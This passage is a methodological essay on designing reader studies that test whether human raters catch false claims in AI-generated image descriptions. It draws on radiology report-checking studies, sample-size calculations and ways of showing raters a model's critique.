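Such a pattern is more persuasive when it holds across model families. Six of Sunkavalli's 12 models were versions of Claude, so the panel is closer to four independent readers than to 12. Leaving out one provider at a time is therefore a better check than leaving out one model at a time. Neither check covers a new version of a judge, so the developer would have to test that version before relying on it.

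## Designing a reader study of multimodal raters

Many AI systems now draft radiology reports, and developers test them by asking radiologists to check the drafts against the images. A report is a list of claims about an image, so the radiologists are already doing a version of the rater's job, and these tests are the closest existing practice to a reader study of raters. However, they use the radiologists' judgments to measure the AI, whereas a study of raters would measure the judgments themselves.

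The quality of this work is uneven. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias.

### How radiologists judge AI-written reports

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a report-writing model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Radiologists corrected each report sentence by sentence and added anything missing. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the original reports.

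Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, compared reports from five models with radiologists' emergency-department reports. Reports from one model, AIRead, were rated acceptable in 84.5% of ratings, compared with 74.3% for the radiologists' reports. *MRI2Rep* (2026) covers reports on liver scans, and *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* covers those on X-ray videos of the heart's arteries.

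| | Readers | Cases | Hidden from readers | Reference standard | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 9, with 3 per report | 600 (561 analysed) | Who wrote the report | The readers' own judgment | Permutation test and bootstrap |
| Lim and colleagues | 3, who read everything | 478, with 6 reports each | Who wrote the report | The readers' judgment, plus same-day CT for specific findings | Mixed model with reader and case effects |
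| *MRI2Rep* | 2, who read everything | 100, of which 40 had AI reports | Who wrote the report, and the share of AI reports | The readers' own judgment | Acceptance rates and kappa |
| *A multiview video–text model* | 2 | 288, of which both read 77 | Who wrote the report | The readers' own judgment | Fisher's test on 365 ratings |

Sharma and colleagues have the most readers and the most detailed marks, but their results show how unreliable such marks can be. More than 80% of the flagged errors were flagged by only one of the three readers. If every flag was a real error and all the errors were equally hard to find, each reader caught about one in six, and the three together missed more than half. Alternatively, many flags may have been matters of taste. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent reference standard.

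The three most senior radiologists later reviewed every report flagged for a critical error. After their review, the share of AI reports free of critical errors rose from 95.4% to 96.9%, and the share of original reports free of them rose from 97.0% to 98.8%. But they did not review unflagged reports, so the review could only remove errors from the count.

Lim and colleagues' analysis allows for strict and lenient readers, but not for readers who differ in how much they favour one model over another, which would be hard to estimate with only three readers. Blinding was weak because the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words and MedGemma's had a median of 275. All three readers are authors of the paper, which lists AIRead's maker among its affiliations. The study gives a useful ranking of six kinds of report on the same patients, but readers saw all six together, so a finding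 in one report could alert them to its absence from another.

*MRI2Rep* describes almost perfect agreement between its two radiologists, with a kappa of 0.97, but this doesn't fit their acceptance rates. One radiologist accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the originals, and the other accepted 70% and 100%, so they must have disagreed on at least five of the 100 reports. For decisions to accept or reject, that limits kappa to about 0.77. The paper also treats its model judge's lower acceptance rate, 61.8%, as a desirable conservative bias. A low rate means the judge is strict, but it could still be rejecting the wrong reports.

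The angiogram study showed readers one report at a time, which avoids comparisons between neighbouring reports. Its statistical test treats all 365 ratings as independent, although they came from two people.

The choice of threshold also affects how AI reports compare with radiologists' reports. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises a study of 1,539 people in which seven radiologists found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable with at most minor revision. When they allowed no revision, the figures were 66.8% and 75.7%. *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026) instead had radiologists guess which of two reports a person had written. This doesn't test whether the AI report is correct, because it can pass for a human one and still be wrong.

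### A study of claim-by-claim marking

Sharma and colleagues had their readers work sentence by sentence, but they had no comparison group that rated whole reports. So they couldn't show whether working that way helps. A study of raters could test this directly by asking whether people detect false claims better when they judge every claim than when they rate the answer as a whole. Nobody appears to have run such a study. Here is a possible design:

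| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Raters | 12 people, recruited and tested in the same way as the developer's usual raters |
| Main items | 300 photographs, each with one eight-claim answer; 150 answers contain one false claim |
| Reference standard | Three checkers, who don't serve as raters |
| Whole-answer format | One suspicion score from 0 to 100 |
| Marking format | A verdict on each claim, then the same suspicion score |
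| Order | Six raters start with each format |
| Washout | At least four weeks between the two sessions |
| Added-error arm | A third session with 80 new photographs |
| Primary outcome | Difference in average AUC between the formats |
| Main analysis | Obuchowski–Rockette, with raters and answers both random |
| Reward model | One, scored on the same 300 answers |

Each item is a photograph with two versions of an answer, which differ in one claim, such as whether a kettle is red or blue. A random draw decides which version the raters see, so length and style can't give the errors away. Half of the false claims should be real model mistakes, and the investigator should plant the other half. Real mistakes are more typical, but the set can include only those that the checkers noticed.

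The checkers should judge each claim against the photograph and ignore any existing caption. In *Beyond Report Imitation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a blinded reader to compare statements from ultrasound reports with the saved images. The images didn't support 25.2% of the statements that the team considered scorable. The doctors may well have been right, since they had watched the whole scan, but those statements would be poor reference labels for anyone who sees only the images. A photo caption that names the month or a kitchen's owner has the same problem.

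**Confidence scale.** In both formats, the last question is how likely the answer is to contain at least one false claim. A score above 50 counts as an objection, so the same number provides both a verdict and a ranking. In the marking format, the investigator could instead use the highest suspicion given to any single claim, but this belongs in a secondary analysis because it would mix the effect of marking with the effect of calculating the score differently.

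A rater who objects to the wrong claim still gets credit in the AUC. Researchers could estimate how often this happens in the whole-answer format by having raters judge 30 extra answers at the end of that session and pick the most suspicious claim after each score. Asking raters to pick a claim throughout the session would turn whole-answer rating into a kind of marking.

**Order and washout.** The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. The gap should help raters forget the kitchen, but someone who has spent hours checking claims one at a time may keep doing so when asked for a single score, which would make marking look less useful than it is. The investigator should therefore report the gain separately for the six raters who started with each format. Comparing only the first sessions avoids the problem, but different people would then be using each format, which would raise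 the standard error from about 0.016 to 0.027 under the invented variances used below.

**Added-error arm.** The third session uses the four-version test to check whether an obvious error makes raters miss a subtle one. It comes last so that it can't affect the main comparison. Raters mark only the claims they think are false, because having to judge every claim might prevent the effect. Each rater sees 20 answers of each version, which gives 240 chances to catch a subtle error with the obvious one present and 240 without it. A drop in hits from 60% to 50% would be a little over two standard errors, even before allowing for overlap between the ratings, so this arm could detect only a large effect.

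The reward model scores whole answers and has no second format, so it isn't part of the main comparison. The investigator can treat it as a fixed reader and compare its AUC with the raters' average individual AUC by repeatedly resampling the raters and the answers. Scores that aren't comparable across photographs would lower the model's AUC, so it should also score the unused version of each answer, which gives its pairwise accuracy on 300 pairs. The two versions are equally detailed, so a model that rewards informativeness over accuracy will have higher pairwise accuracy here than on pairs where the false answer is more detailed.

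The investigator should register the primary outcome before collecting data, then publish each rater's AUC, hit rate and false-alarm rate in each format, along with the time each format took. Time matters because if marking takes twice as long, a developer could instead collect whole-answer ratings from two people and average them. The report should also state how many claims the checkers dropped as unclear and give the estimated variance components, which would help the next investigator choose a sample size.

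After the study, the checkers will probably want to recheck "true" claims that several raters flagged. Rechecking them is sensible, but it can't reveal errors that every rater missed. The write-up should include the results from both before and after any corrections.

### Choosing the mix of answers

If one answer in 20 contained a false claim, a random sample of 300 would include about 15 flawed answers, too few to estimate the AUC precisely. Making half the answers flawed avoids this problem.

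The way an investigator finds the extra flawed answers also affects what the study can measure. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) had two radiologists review 45 reports, of which an AI system had flagged 41. They could judge whether the flags were correct, but they could learn very little from four unflagged reports about what the system misses. Using a model judge to collect flawed answers would cause a similar problem, because the set would mostly contain errors that model judges can find.

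A high share of flawed answers can also change how people rate. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with about 12% in a test session where half the cases showed cancer.

The AUC seems less sensitive to the mix of normal and abnormal cases. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on the AUC. This makes sense if, when prevalence changes, people mainly shift their criterion for calling an image abnormal. That is a good reason to make the AUC the primary outcome and to warn that hit rates in everyday work may differ from those in the study.

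The share of objections that are correct depends on how many answers are flawed, even if raters behave the same way. A rater with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate is right in 80% of its objections when half the answers are flawed, but in only 17% when 5% are flawed.

Raters will notice that the set contains many errors, so the instructions should mention it. "This set contains more errors than usual" seems better than an exact percentage of errors, which could encourage raters to aim for a quota. Both formats use the same instructions and answers, so any shift in criterion should affect the two formats about equally.

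People may also behave differently when they know they are in a study. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had radiologists reread mammograms they had originally interpreted in the clinic. The radiologists had performed better in the clinic, and they differed more from one another in the laboratory. This effect should distort the comparison of formats less than the absolute scores, but the VIPER mammography study didn't reproduce its parent trial's result, which suggests that the comparison can be affected too.

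A developer with a regular rating team can check for both effects with fairly little effort by mixing a few dozen of the study's answers into ordinary work over several weeks. This would show whether marking still helps when errors are rare and raters aren't thinking about a test.

### More raters or more answers?

The sample size depends on variance components that nobody has measured for this task, so these calculations reuse the invented values from the comparison of two rating interfaces. That comparison assumed an error variance of 0.0012 with 200 answers, and a variance σ²_TR of 0.0004, which reflects how much raters differ in their gain from the new format.

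Twelve raters judging 200 answers would give a standard error of 0.0187, and five raters judging 400 would give 0.0190. Both plans would take 140 hours if each rater spends three minutes on an answer over both sessions and the three checkers spend a combined six minutes on it. The second plan needs 2,000 ratings in each format instead of 2,400, but the time this saves would be spent checking 200 more answers.

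The twelve-rater plan is still better, because the test is stricter with fewer raters. The observed gain would have to reach about 0.044 to be significant with five raters, compared with 0.037 with twelve. If the true gain were 0.05, the twelve-rater study would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting it and the five-rater study about 63%. Extending the twelve-rater study to 300 answers lowers the standard error to 0.016 and raises the chance to about 87%, which is why the design above uses 300.

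Published simulations seem to disagree about whether, for a fixed total number of ratings, it is better to rate more items or to collect more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated models using distributions fitted to real ratings, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. It often got better results with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings per item. In contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations, and found that rankings of translation systems were more repeatable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document for half as many documents.

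Homan and colleagues' result depends partly on what they measured. It holds for the average distance between a model's ratings and people's ratings, which becomes more precise as each item gets more ratings. When they instead counted the items on which one model was closer than the other to people's ratings, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, because a small change in an item's average rating rarely changes which model is closer.

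The source of the noise also matters. People disagree about toxicity, so a single rating is a poor guide to what most people think. Riley and colleagues' translators were experienced and followed detailed guidelines, and the documents accounted for more of the variation than the translators did.

Neither simulation tests the choice between twelve raters and five. Homan and colleagues treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In Riley and colleagues' study, the ratings came from a pool of six or seven translators whether each document received one rating or two, so a second rating added no new raters. Pandita and colleagues did track individual raters, and this increased the number of raters needed. In their fully crossed data, the best result on the average-distance measure came with 100 ratings per item, compared with 40 when they ignored who gave each rating.

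In the marking study, the answer depends mostly on how much raters differ in their gain. These are the standard errors for three invented values:

| Variation in raters' gains (σ²_TR) | 12 raters, 200 answers | 5 raters, 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0168 | 0.0141 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0187 | 0.0190 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0204 | 0.0228 |

Adding answers is the better choice if marking helps every rater equally, but adding raters is better if marking helps some a lot and others find it a nuisance. I expect noticeable differences between raters, since a careful person may already check every claim without being told to. A pilot with a few raters would give only a rough estimate of σ²_TR, so planning for the higher value seems safer.

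Riley and colleagues' strongest recommendation, which applies either way, is to have the same person rate every system's translation of a given document. In one of their two datasets, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would agree. The crossed design follows the same principle.

### Raters who see a model's critique

Developers may also want to show raters a model's critique, such as a note that the kettle in the photograph looks blue. There are three main ways to study this.

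In **independent** reading, the rater never sees the model's critique, and the developer combines the rater's score with the model's afterwards. Neither score can influence the other, so the rater can't copy the model's mistakes.

In **sequential** reading, the rater gives a score, which the software locks, then sees the critique and gives a second score. The two scores show which verdicts changed after the critique. If 80 verdicts out of 1,000 went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, the net gain would be 5 percentage points. But a second look at the photograph might help even without a critique, so a fair comparison would have raters look again and rescore some of the answers without one.

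In a **crossover** study, raters work with the critique in one session and without it in another, and half of them start with the critique. This takes longer, but it is closer to normal use, where a rater sees the critique from the start and may look less carefully because of it. Sequential reading can't measure that effect, because raters must commit to an opinion before seeing the critique. Sharma and colleagues raise the same concern about radiologists, who might approve an AI draft without noticing what it omits, but acknowledge that they didn't test it.

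Hong and colleagues at Mass General Brigham had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI-drafted reports. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, the drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved quality scores. *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* describes the study as sequential, with one session for each condition. If everyone did the unaided session first, as is usual in such designs, practice could explain some of the gain.

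Readers' trust can also change during a study. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a similar experiment by the same group, in which radiologists accepted more drafts without revision as time went on. Hong and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence. It could mean that the radiologists had learned when the drafts were reliable, or that they had stopped checking. To distinguish the two, a study of raters should include some critiques that the investigator knows to be wrong, spread evenly over the session. If readers accept more of these as the session goes on, they may have stopped checking.

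Another option is to give the critique to one group of raters and not to another. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* used this design with junior radiologists, who wrote separate reports on the same patients. Average report quality was 4.36 with AI assistance and 4.12 without it. No radiologist could remember a case from an earlier session, but any difference in skill between the groups affects the result.

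Asking people whether a critique helped is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists and trainees look for errors in 100 trainee reports, then showed them GPT-4o's feedback. The readers called the feedback helpful 87% of the time. When they called it unhelpful and explained why, it had usually contradicted their judgment. But a critique can correct a rater's verdict only by contradicting it. The readers never gave a second verdict, so the study can't show whether the feedback made them more accurate. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) also relies on a questionnaire, with two radiologists and ten cases, which is enough to find problems with an interface but not to measure the interface's effect on accuracy.

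### Is it worth the cost?

The marking study would take roughly 300 hours of paid work, including the extra checking needed to find real errors, and at least four weeks must pass between the main sessions. Developers release new models every few weeks, so they may object that they can't spend months on each benchmark.

The objection is right for routine comparisons of reward models. A developer choosing between two can test both on the same answers and calculate an interval for the difference, without new human ratings. The checked answers are the expensive part of that benchmark, and the developer can reuse them as long as they stay private and their errors resemble those of current models.

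A full study makes more sense for decisions that affect a lot of later work. Suppose the developer is about to buy 100,000 ratings at one minute each, or about 1,670 hours. If each rating takes two minutes with marking, adopting it would add another 1,670 hours, more than five times the hours needed to test whether marking helps.

A smaller study is possible if the developer accepts a narrower conclusion. If the developer has five permanent raters and no plans to hire others, a fixed-rater analysis is enough. Dropping the added-error session would save about 40 hours. Dropping the independent checkers would save more, but the developer, like Sharma and colleagues, would then have hundreds of flagged errors and no way to know how many are real.
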